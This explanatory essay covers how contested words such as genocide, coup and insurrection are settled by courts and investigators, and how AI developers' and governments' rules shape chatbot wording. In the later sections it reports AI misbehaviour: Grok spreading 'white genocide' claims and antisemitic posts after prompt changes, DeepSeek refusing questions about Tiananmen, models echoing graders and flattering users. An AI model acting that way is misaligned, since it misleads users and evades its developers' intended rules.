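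Leaders seldom write down a plan to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer intent from a pattern of conduct. They accept the inference only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". As Martin recounts, Bosnia's case against Serbia met this standard only for the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, and Croatia's case didn't meet it at all.

The court's most recent case concerned the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, says the judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and the operations partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages.

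On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) notes that the court had never before ruled that a state committed the crime. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges considered the background of discrimination, hate speech and forced displacement; the selection of Rohingya villages and victims; the sexual violence and attacks on children; and how systematic and extensive the operations were.

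They then asked whether anything else could explain the army's conduct. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents, but the majority found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the abuses.

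The majority and the dissenters agreed that genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference but needn't be the attacker's only intent. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) explains this distinction, which people outside the law often get wrong. An army may want to defeat rebels, take land and destroy a people at the same time. Another motive defeats the charge only if the evidence supports it and it excludes an intent to destroy the group.

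Some lawyers think the court has loosened its test. Milanovic wrote in EJIL: Talk! that the majority kept the strict standard but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than in earlier cases, which he considers legitimate on the whole. In *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), Cohen and Shany object that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

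Even so, a writer can drop "alleged" and say in their own voice that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The court had jurisdiction and heard both sides. Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explained before the ruling that it could not be appealed. The writer can mention the split vote if someone asks how certain the finding is.

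The writer should also claim no more than the judges decided. The judges voted 14 to one to reject the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. They also found no conclusive proof for the charge of preventing births.

### What other findings establish

News reports often treat other official statements about genocide as if they were judgments. The most common mistake concerns provisional orders, in which judges tell a state what to do while a case is pending, without deciding whether genocide has happened. In January 2024 the ICJ found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians in Gaza were plausible, and many people took this to mean that the judges thought genocide was plausible. Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it ruled, corrected them in a BBC interview that April. She said the court had decided that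 Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, not that the claim of genocide was plausible.

UN investigators examine the evidence in far more detail than judges do at that stage, but they usually apply a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", and the accused government often refuses to cooperate. The ICJ's treatment of UN reports on Myanmar is a useful model. According to EJIL: Talk!, the judges were somewhat cautious about the fact-finding mission's conclusions because of this lower standard, though they found its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to a second UN body, which had collected evidence to the criminal standard.

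A government's declaration is weaker evidence. The UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect warns that such declarations mix politics with law and that nobody should treat them as authoritative, at least outside the countries that make them. The value of a scholar's or campaign group's opinion depends on its reasoning. When the International Association of Genocide Scholars resolved in August 2025 that Israel's conduct in Gaza met the legal definition of genocide, 86% of those who voted agreed, but fewer than a third of its members voted.

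| Kind of finding | Myanmar | Gaza | How to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment | Genocide, by nine votes to six, November 2026 | None yet | Own voice |
| Provisional order | January 2020 | Three orders in 2024 | Report what the court ordered |
| UN inquiry | Called in 2018 for the prosecution of generals for genocide | Found genocide, September 2025 | Attribute, and give the standard of proof |
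| Government declaration | The US declared genocide, March 2022 | South Africa alleges genocide; Israel and the US reject the charge | Attribute, and mention any interest in the outcome |
| Scholar or campaign group | Several found genocide before the court did | Many find genocide; others dispute the intent | Attribute, and give the reasoning |

### The dispute over Gaza

South Africa filed its case against Israel in December 2023. According to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026), Israel submitted its written defence in March 2026, South Africa's reply is due in November 2027, and Israel's next response in May 2029. Hearings normally come after the written arguments, so a judgment before 2030 looks unlikely.

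The court has meanwhile issued three binding provisional orders, as Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026) reports. They require Israel to prevent acts of genocide and let aid into Gaza. In August 2026 South Africa submitted evidence that Israel had disobeyed them. A committee of judges can examine such evidence and recommend action to the full court, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Africa says Israel failed to comply with ICJ orders*. A finding that Israel broke an order about aid would be serious, but it wouldn't be a finding of genocide.

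The most detailed official finding so far is from the UN commission of inquiry, which concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention with intent to destroy the Palestinians in Gaza. It relied on statements by Israeli leaders and the conduct of the war. Amnesty International uses the word "genocide" in its own voice, as in a press release carried by allAfrica, *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026).

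Israel denies the charge and dismissed the commission's report as distorted and false. It says that its forces target Hamas, not Palestinian civilians, that it has taken steps to let aid in, and that its conduct follows international law. Its defenders add that it warned civilians to leave areas it was about to attack, which they argue an army trying to destroy a people would not do. They also say that Hamas caused many of the deaths by fighting from among civilians.

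The Myanmar judgment helps each side on different points. Milanovic notes in EJIL: Talk! that the vast majority of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power when soldiers killed or abused them, whereas in Gaza the fighting caused most of the deaths. That makes it harder to exclude a military explanation for the more than 70,000 deaths in Gaza. But the court held that a killing can count towards genocide even if the laws of war allow it, and that a second motive doesn't exclude an intent to destroy, so the aim of fighting Hamas is not a complete defence. The restrictions on food and water may prove more important than the bombing, because they are harder to explain as part of combat.

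For now, a writer should attribute "genocide" in Gaza and show how much support the charge has. "Some critics call it genocide" would be misleading, because a UN commission reached that conclusion after a long investigation. A fair short answer would give the death toll and the restrictions on aid, then say that the UN commission, Amnesty and many scholars have found genocide, that Israel denies it and says it is fighting Hamas, and that the ICJ hasn't ruled.

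### Coups and American aid

Intent is much less of a problem with "coup", because most coups happen in public. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose list of coups since 1950 many researchers use, define a coup as an open, illegal attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove a country's chief executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Other scholars set different limits. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, for example, also records "auto-coups", in which leaders use illegal means to stay in office.

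Under Powell and Thyne's definition, neither a popular uprising nor a foreign invasion is a coup. Many lawyers think the US raid that removed Nicolás Maduro was illegal, but foreign soldiers carried it out and his vice-president took over, so "coup" is the wrong word.

On 3 July 2013 Egypt's defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, announced that Mohamed Morsi was no longer president and suspended the constitution. Soldiers detained Morsi, whom Egyptians had elected a year earlier. These facts fit almost any scholarly definition of a coup.

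The US government nevertheless refused to say whether it was a coup. For decades, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending laws that stops most aid to a government after the military deposes a "duly elected head of government". Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Obama administration officials decided that the law didn't require them to determine whether a coup had happened, and that doing so wasn't in the national interest. They held back some weapons that autumn for other stated reasons, but they never applied the clause.

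The refusal reflected the consequences of using the word "coup", not what had happened in Cairo. Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president on 26 July 2023, and the basic facts were clear within days, but American officials did not formally call it a coup until 10 October. An AI system that waited for the State Department to use the word would have given evasive answers about Niger for eleven weeks and about Egypt indefinitely.

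Supporters of Morsi's removal had a better argument than the administration's silence, because millions of Egyptians had demonstrated against him. Secretary of State John Kerry said that the army had been "restoring democracy". A fair account includes the demonstrations, which show that the army's action was popular. But a coup can be popular, and the army still removed the president. A writer can say in their own voice that the army deposed Morsi in a coup after mass protests.

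Waiting for a court would make little sense here, because whoever wins a coup usually gains influence over the courts. In Egypt the army appointed the head of the Supreme Constitutional Court as interim president. Attributing the word is more appropriate when the legality of an event is in serious doubt. Brazil's Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 through the constitution's impeachment procedure. Her supporters called this a coup because they thought the charges were a pretext. A writer should report that argument without calling the removal a coup in their own voice.

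### Riot and insurrection at the US Capitol

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol and stopped Congress for several hours from certifying Joe Biden's election as president. About 140 police officers were hurt. "Riot" and "attack on the Capitol" are accurate descriptions that a writer can use without attribution. "Peaceful protest" is a false description of the crowd that fought the police, although many people who went to Washington that day hurt nobody and never entered the building. Trump has called it "a day of love".

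"Insurrection" adds the claim that the crowd used force against the authority of the government. The word has legal consequences because the Fourteenth Amendment bars people from public office if they swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. The amendment doesn't define the term.

Two state courts heard evidence on the question. In September 2022 a New Mexico judge found that the attack was an insurrection and removed a county commissioner, Couy Griffin, who had joined it. In November 2023 a Colorado judge, after a hearing in which Trump's lawyers took part, found that Trump had engaged in insurrection but that the ban didn't cover presidents. Colorado's Supreme Court agreed that he had engaged in insurrection and, by four votes to three, barred him from the ballot. It reasoned that any definition of insurrection would cover a group's public use of force to prevent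 a peaceful transfer of power. In March 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision because states can't enforce the ban against candidates for federal office. The justices didn't say whether there had been an insurrection.

Congress gave a mixed answer. The House of Representatives voted 232 to 197 to impeach Trump for "incitement of insurrection". The Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict, ten votes short of the two-thirds needed. Several senators who voted to acquit said the Senate had no power to try a former president. Later that year, Congress awarded medals to the police in a law that attributes the attack to "a mob of insurrectionists". The Senate passed it without objection.

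Defenders of those involved reply that prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people, but none with the federal crime of insurrection. They also say the crowd had few guns and no plan to govern, and that Trump had told it to march "peacefully and patriotically". Many in the crowd believed they were stopping a stolen election.

The argument about charges is weaker than it sounds, because juries convicted leaders of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of seditious conspiracy. That crime carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the maximum for insurrection. Trump's pardons and commutations in January 2025 released people from punishment but didn't change what happened. People used force to stop the count, even if a sincere belief in fraud explains why.

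The defenders have a stronger case about individuals. Someone who walked through an open door, took photographs and left was trespassing, and calling that person an insurrectionist would need separate evidence. The legal basis for calling the whole event an insurrection is also incomplete, because the Supreme Court reversed the most thorough decision on other grounds and no national court has settled the definition. The most defensible wording is "the attack on the Capitol", with a sentence saying that courts in Colorado and New Mexico found it to be an insurrection. If a person asks directly whether it was an insurrection, the AI should give those findings first and then say that nobody was convicted of that crime.

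Using its own definitions, the Cline Center classified the events as an attempted coup within weeks, and later as an attempted auto-coup. This is a scholarly classification, so a writer should attribute it to the Center.

### A rule for using the word without attribution

These cases suggest that a writer can use such a word in their own voice if a court with authority over the question has heard the accused side and made a final ruling that the word applies. Without a judgment, the writer can still use the word if established facts satisfy every part of a widely accepted definition and no serious independent dispute remains. Otherwise the writer should attribute the word, preferably to the body that examined the evidence most carefully.

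The word "independent" prevents a government from vetoing a description of its own conduct. Turkey denies that the Ottoman Empire's destruction of its Armenians from 1915 was genocide, but genocide scholars elsewhere overwhelmingly accept the term. The ICJ can't settle the question, because the Genocide Convention doesn't cover events before it took effect in 1951. The UN Office on Genocide Prevention and the Responsibility to Protect accepts "genocide" as a historical reference for such events, and a writer can use it for the Armenians without attribution. Gaza is different for now, because lawyers with no part in the conflict also disagree about intent.

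A court's rejection of a genocide claim needs equally careful wording. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that in such cases the court has no power to rule on violations that fall short of genocide. If the judges one day decide that South Africa hasn't proved its case against Israel, it would be accurate to write that they weren't convinced of genocidal intent, but not that they had cleared Israel of war crimes.

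### The objection that courts take too long

Bosnia began its case in March 1993, during the war, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave its judgment in February 2007 (*Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*). The Myanmar case took seven years. Some cases cannot be brought at all. The US declared in January 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, and the UN human rights office said in 2022 that China's conduct there might amount to crimes against humanity. China denies both charges. It has also rejected the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the Genocide Convention, so no other state can take it to the court under that treaty. A rule that reserved "genocide" for judges would therefore protect governments that reject a court's jurisdiction.

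This is a strong objection to relying on courts alone, which is why a writer may use a word when the facts are established and no serious independent dispute remains. The UN office's stricter advice, to follow the courts, suits officials who work for an organisation of governments, but a writer has less reason to be so strict. The objection still doesn't justify asserting genocide whenever a court is slow, because a long wait isn't evidence of intent.

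Attribution also does less harm than the objection suggests. In 2018 a writer could have said that Myanmar's army had killed thousands of Rohingya, burned their villages and driven some 700,000 people into Bangladesh, and that UN investigators wanted its generals tried for genocide. Readers would have known nearly everything that mattered eight years before the judgment. Survivors may still feel that an attributed word treats their account as doubtful. That is a real harm, and a writer can reduce it by stating the killings plainly and attributing only the legal conclusion.

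Under the Genocide Convention, governments' duty to prevent genocide begins when they learn, or should have learned, of a serious risk that it will happen, so they also don't need a final ruling before they act. When someone asks an AI system whether their country should respond to a massacre, the system can therefore give a useful answer about that risk long before a court decides whether the massacre was genocide.

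## Reading the rules that companies and governments set for AI models

An AI developer has to shape a model's habits in advance because it has no staff between the model and the reader, whereas a broadcaster can settle a disputed word with a memo to its staff. Several developers now publish documents describing the habits they want. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) calls these documents "model specs" and notes that "little independent guidance exists for writing them". The US and Chinese governments have also set rules on the political content of AI answers.

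### How a written rule reaches an answer

A language model first learns from a large amount of text and picks up the word choices of the people who wrote it. If most of them called an event a riot, the model will tend to do the same. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on scores that people or other models give its own answers. Developers apply written rules at this stage. For example, graders following a rule can mark down answers that dodge the question, and further training makes such answers rarer. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers.

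Developers can also give a model standing instructions, usually called a system prompt or system message. The model receives this text at the start of every conversation, and users don't normally see it. Training is slow, but an engineer can change a system prompt in minutes, so a developer could use one to set the model's word for an event on the day it happens.

A bad edit to a system prompt spreads just as fast. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts so that outsiders could see such changes.

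Even with good instructions, a model's answers can differ from its developer's rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why its models don't yet fully follow them:

- Training may lag behind the text, which OpenAI usually writes up to three months ahead of what its models do.
- Training can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule. If graders tend to prefer answers that echo their own vocabulary, for example, a model will learn to echo.
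- No training can cover every situation, and a dispute over a name that begins tomorrow is certain to be missing.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. It may have learned to write "massacre" about one famous event without learning to state other well-documented killings plainly.

A published rule is therefore good evidence of what a developer intends but weaker evidence of what its model will write. Someone who gets an evasive answer can't tell from the answer alone whether the model was following a rule or breaking one. If the developer has published the rule, outsiders can at least tell which it was.

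### Objectivity as the default

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. On factual questions, they should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally give the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But they should clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

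That exception is of limited help with contested terms. People who argue about Gaza or Myanmar disagree about whether genocide happened, and hardly any of them are asking whether it is justified. The Spec has no separate rule for deciding whether genocide happened. A model has to recognise this as mainly a question of fact and law, to which the rule about evidence applies, even though the subject is as emotive as any moral dispute.

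OpenAI comes closest to a rule about wording when it tells models to avoid "subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources" on sensitive topics. This is close to the BBC's rule on "terrorist" and has a similar gap, because OpenAI doesn't define "subjective". If a model counted every condemning word as subjective, it would have to attribute the word "massacre" to a source every time, even when the massacre was well documented.

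When people hold several views, the model should present the strongest arguments for each. For the raid on Venezuela, that would mean explaining the argument that an opposition politician could have consented to it. This argument is more substantial than the official phrase "law enforcement operation". The model should also give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

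Wide acceptance of a view usually reflects strong evidence in science, but often doesn't in politics. Most Republicans in the UMass Amherst poll described the events of 6 January 2021 as a protest, and many people in Turkey reject the word "genocide" for the killing of the Armenians. The Spec doesn't explain how to treat a view with wide acceptance but weak support, or whose acceptance counts. It favours views that reliable sources support, so the most sensible reading is probably that popularity is a reason to mention and explain a view, while evidence determines what the model asserts in its own voice.

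OpenAI also expects its models to be forthright about how confident they are, and it counts deliberately withholding important information as a kind of lying. The Spec's section on expressing uncertainty ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong one. By this ranking, hedging makes a right answer worse when the facts are settled. CBC's old wording for the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a hedged right answer, though there had been no need to hedge for 25 years.

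### False neutrality and refusal

OpenAI tells its models to answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", in cases with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". Journalists more often call false neutrality "false balance". The model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't issue a blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user. If a user denies a well-documented massacre, the model should therefore present the evidence without moralizing.

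This rule's examples are very easy. The model should say yes when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, or whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war. Neither example shows how to decide whether an opposing view is "valid", which is the hard part with political events, because a government accused of a crime nearly always offers another explanation. Even the judges in the Myanmar case split over whether another explanation was reasonable. The Spec doesn't give the model a way to distinguish a serious alternative from a bare denial, and the model needs one.

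OpenAI is much clearer about refusals and says its models should never avoid a topic only because it is sensitive. The company argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

This argument works best when a government is suppressing the facts. It works less well on the first day of a crisis, when there may be no established account to endorse, or when two governments give different accounts. A simpler objection to refusals applies in all these cases. When a chatbot won't discuss an event, people who already know about it lose little, but others are left with whatever they hear elsewhere.

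In the Spec's example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. In June 1989 Chinese troops killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of civilians in Beijing while ending pro-democracy protests centred on the square. OpenAI's approved answer begins with the "protests and massacre", gives their other name, the June Fourth Incident, and describes how the protests started. It ends by explaining that China still censors the subject heavily and that many younger people there have never heard of the events.

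One of the two answers that OpenAI rejects is an apology that the question is beyond the model's scope, followed by a suggestion to talk about something else. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the same reply to questions about Tiananmen.

The other rejected answer is a cheerful paragraph about the square. It covers the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, the parades and the monuments, but never mentions 1989. It is worse than the refusal because most of its statements are true, and a reader who had never heard of the massacre could be satisfied with it. After a refusal, that reader would at least know that something was missing.

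The approved answer is less helpful for someone choosing words. It uses "massacre" without attributing the word to anyone, which the evidence justifies, but OpenAI doesn't explain why the word is acceptable under a rule against subjective terms. The Spec also leaves out the middle of the answer, where the model would have to write who fired, how many people died and where, all of which affect the choice of name. Much of the killing took place on the streets leading to the square, so some writers who accept "massacre" avoid "Tiananmen Square massacre". The example requires a model to discuss the killings without making clear how it should describe them.

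### Who can change the default

The Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers (the customers who build products on its models), then instructions from users. OpenAI's default rules also have a rank, which determines how easily others can override them.

| Default rule, October 2025 | Rank | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Take an objective point of view | User | An explicit instruction from a user or developer |
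| Do not lie, including by omission | User | An explicit instruction from a user or developer |
| Do not treat any topic as off limits | Guideline | An explicit instruction, or just the context |

A user can therefore ask for a speech arguing that the US kidnapped Nicolás Maduro, and the model should generally write it. But a user who asks "Why did the US kidnap Maduro?" has used the word without telling the model to adopt it. OpenAI explains that defaults such as objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". People who want a different stance have to request it, so that the change is visible.

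A customisation may be visible only to the person who makes it. In one OpenAI example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks for its view, it firmly opposes the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows such customisation, but its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception. A political party could presumably build a chatbot that used the party's preferred names for every event, so an unusual name from a chatbot on another organisation's website is weak evidence about the underlying model.

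OpenAI is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT. It has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through ChatGPT's system messages. It has also promised that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country won't override any rule ranked above a guideline. This second promise protects the objectivity rule but not the rule that no topic is off limits, which is a guideline. A broader rule partly closes this gap by forbidding models to steer users through refusals to engage with controversial topics.

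The larger gap is an exception for complying with local law. In February 2022 Russia's media regulator ordered news outlets to stop calling the attack on Ukraine a war or an invasion. A chatbot company that received such an order would have to disobey it, leave the country or change its model's answers. OpenAI has committed to being open about significant changes of this sort, so users should at least be able to find out that a law affected the wording.

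### The reorganised Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* record that the 18 August update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Users often introduce contested terms through such premises, in questions that take a kidnapping or an arrest for granted.

The much larger revision of 29 October arranged the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

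Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because they seem likely to welcome it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. Most other rules also remain defaults that people can change.

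In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz found that the ranking of instructions is fundamentally unchanged and that OpenAI's basic public commitments, including its promises about ChatGPT, have not changed at all.

Two of the changes could still affect wording. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed guidance on style and now says that style should adapt to what people prefer. It has also added a section on using context, including past conversations and stored memories, to understand what someone wants. Both changes are reasonable in general, but the choice between "captured" and "kidnapped" looks like a matter of style. A model that treated it as one could learn from a user's past chats which verb that person prefers and use it. The rule against inferring a perspective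 should prevent this if the model recognises that a single verb can convey a perspective.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The same is true of the older example about tall people. Readers would learn much more from an example that showed what to call a disputed raid and why.

### Rules at xAI and Microsoft

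The prompts that xAI published in 2025 were blunter than OpenAI's rules. In one, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In early July xAI added that Grok shouldn't shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, Musk's social network.

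xAI removed that line, but it later put most of the blame on some older instructions that an update had accidentally brought back. One of them told Grok to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" it was answering and to reflect them in its reply. The company concluded that Grok had copied the views of extremist users. This is an extreme case, and several instructions were at work, so it doesn't show what any one of them would have done alone. Even so, xAI's own diagnosis is a warning about any rule that tells a model to match a user's language, since the model may match the politics as well.

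Microsoft has also published a 37-page draft code that will guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft concentrates on keeping humans in control of very powerful AI, which is a different problem from choosing between "raid" and "invasion".

### What the US government requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies only to the language models that federal agencies buy, and requires those models to follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate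 its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Much of this overlaps with the Model Spec. The order cites as a failure a model that objected to misgendering someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, the same scenario OpenAI uses in its example. But the only ideology the order names as a dogma is one the president opposes. A company trying to comply could reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for bias in one direction than in the other.

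Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the specification or evaluation results. A company that publishes its policy on contested terms, with reasons, is therefore better placed to comply than one that applies the same policy in secret.

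The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and tests for bias.

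Neither document explains how to tell whether a particular word is partisan. For example, a model could be called neutral for using either "Gulf of Mexico", the common name, or "Gulf of America", its customer's official term. A vendor that remembers what happened to AP would have a strong incentive to choose the customer's term.

### What China requires

China's rules are openly political. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article also requires providers to make answers more accurate and reliable, and it has no exception for facts that embarrass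 the state.

A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turned these principles into tests. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those used in a test. They also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those tested. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

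The test limits refusals, so a Chinese chatbot that declined every political question would fail. Regulators want the model to answer but to stay within the official account. Chinese officials call the events of 1989 "political turmoil", and a fluent answer that used this phrase and left out the deaths wouldn't count as a refusal. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of neutrality, in China or anywhere else.

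### The missing rulings on particular words

Suppose a model has to describe how US forces took Maduro from Caracas. OpenAI's rule against subjective terms probably excludes "kidnapped" in the model's own voice, but it doesn't clearly exclude "captured" or make "seized" the better choice. The American order wouldn't settle the question either, whereas the BBC memo settled it in three short instructions.

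Developers have good reasons for not publishing a long list of approved words. It would soon be out of date, and every entry would draw objections from some government or campaign group. A model that followed the list mechanically would also have no guidance when a new event occurred. But without a rule, the model's choice of word depends on the text it learned from, the articles it happens to find in a search, or the wording of the question, and nobody has to give a reason for it.

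In explaining the Spec, OpenAI compares its rules to a written constitution, which can't foresee every case and so needs "explicit rulings to resolve messy cases". The Spec's examples partly serve this purpose, but OpenAI deliberately keeps them few. AP made this kind of ruling when it explained why it called the fighting with Iran a war. AI developers could publish similar short rulings on the few events that users ask about most.

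## Writing the answer

Until developers publish such rulings, a model has to choose its words by some general method. The practice of news agencies, broadcasters and courts suggests one with seven steps:

1. State who did what to whom, when and on what scale.
2. Choose the plainest word that those facts satisfy.
3. Use a legal term only to make a legal claim, and name the test.
4. Attribute words of blame.
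5. Answer the question that the person asked.
6. Say in one sentence what the dispute turns on.
7. Swap the parties and check that the same word still fits.

This is the order in which to work, and the finished text may follow a different one. The answer to a yes-or-no question should normally begin with the yes or no, even though the writer can only work it out after collecting the facts.

### Reasons and objections

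The facts come first because people who disagree about a name often agree about the facts, and a reader who rejects the writer's word can still use them. A writer who picks the word first will also tend to notice the facts that suit it. Selecting facts can still slant an answer as much as a label can, as Huff and Kertzer found with "terrorism". No procedure removes that risk, but it helps to include the fact that each side would most like to leave out. For the attack on the US Capitol, those might be the 140 injured police officers and the many demonstrators who never entered the building.

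The plainest word is one that readers understand at once and that implies nothing beyond the facts. It can be a harsh word. If soldiers shoot two hundred unarmed villagers, the plainest word is "massacre". Plenty of readers would treat "seized" and "capturing" as synonyms, as a report in Salina Post (2026), a Kansas news site, apparently did when it used both in one sentence about Nicolás Maduro. But choosing "seized" takes no extra effort, and the readers who notice the difference are often the ones deciding whether to trust the rest of the answer.

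Legal words need more care because they can refer to several laws at once. In *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the Arms Control Association writes that the US and Israel "illegally struck Iran". Many lawyers would agree, but "illegally" doesn't specify whether the strikes broke the UN Charter, the US Constitution or the rules on choosing targets. "Many international lawyers say the strikes violated the UN Charter's ban on using force" is longer, but readers can check it. Specifying the law behind every word would make answers far too legalistic, so an answer can use "war" in its ordinary sense without mentioning the Geneva Conventions.

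Attributing a word of blame to the people who use it lets readers consider the source. But attribution can also make a settled matter look open, so a writer should drop it when the facts establish everything the word implies.

When people ask only whether the US is at war with Iran, an answer about whether the war is justified wastes their time, even if every sentence is fair. Sometimes the literal answer would mislead, usually because the question assumes something false, and the writer then has to correct the assumption, preferably in a clause.

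A sentence explaining the underlying disagreement lets readers see why informed people use different words. Many disputes involve more than one disagreement, so a single sentence will simplify. The best one to explain is the one that would change most people's choice of word if it were settled. When there is no serious dispute, the writer should leave this sentence out, because inventing a dispute would create false balance.

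### Swapping the parties

The easiest way to do the last check is to describe the event without names, as in "Country A's aircraft bombed country B for weeks and killed its leader, and country B fired missiles back." The writer picks a word for that event, then restores the names. If the word now seems too strong or too weak, either some fact justifies changing it or the writer's sympathies are influencing the choice.

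On 5 March 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said of Iran, "We are not at war", and called the bombing a "limited operation". Brian Mast, another Republican, used the term "combat operations". *Is the U.S. at 'War'?* (2026), by the fact-checking group FactCheck.org, quotes both men. A model that treats Russia's "special military operation" as a euphemism should treat Johnson's "limited operation" with equal caution.

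The swap tests consistency, not accuracy. A 1 December report in the Russian daily Kommersant, *Трамп* (2026), called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "military operation". That is close to the Russian government's name for its own war, so a newspaper that used both terms would pass the check while understating both wars. A model could likewise pass by calling every event an "incident".

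No two events are alike, as critics of the check will point out, but a difference justifies a different word only if the word depends on it. "Invaded" fits Russia's attack on Ukraine because its army crossed the border, and "bombed" fits the US attack on Iran because that campaign began from the air. Suppose Russian forces took Volodymyr Zelensky from Kyiv and put him on trial in Moscow. Someone defending "captured" for Maduro and "abducted" for Zelensky might reply that the US had stopped recognising Maduro as president years earlier. That could affect whether the operation was lawful, but in both cases soldiers would have taken a man from his capital by force, so the writer's own verb should be the same.

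### How Wikipedia chooses names

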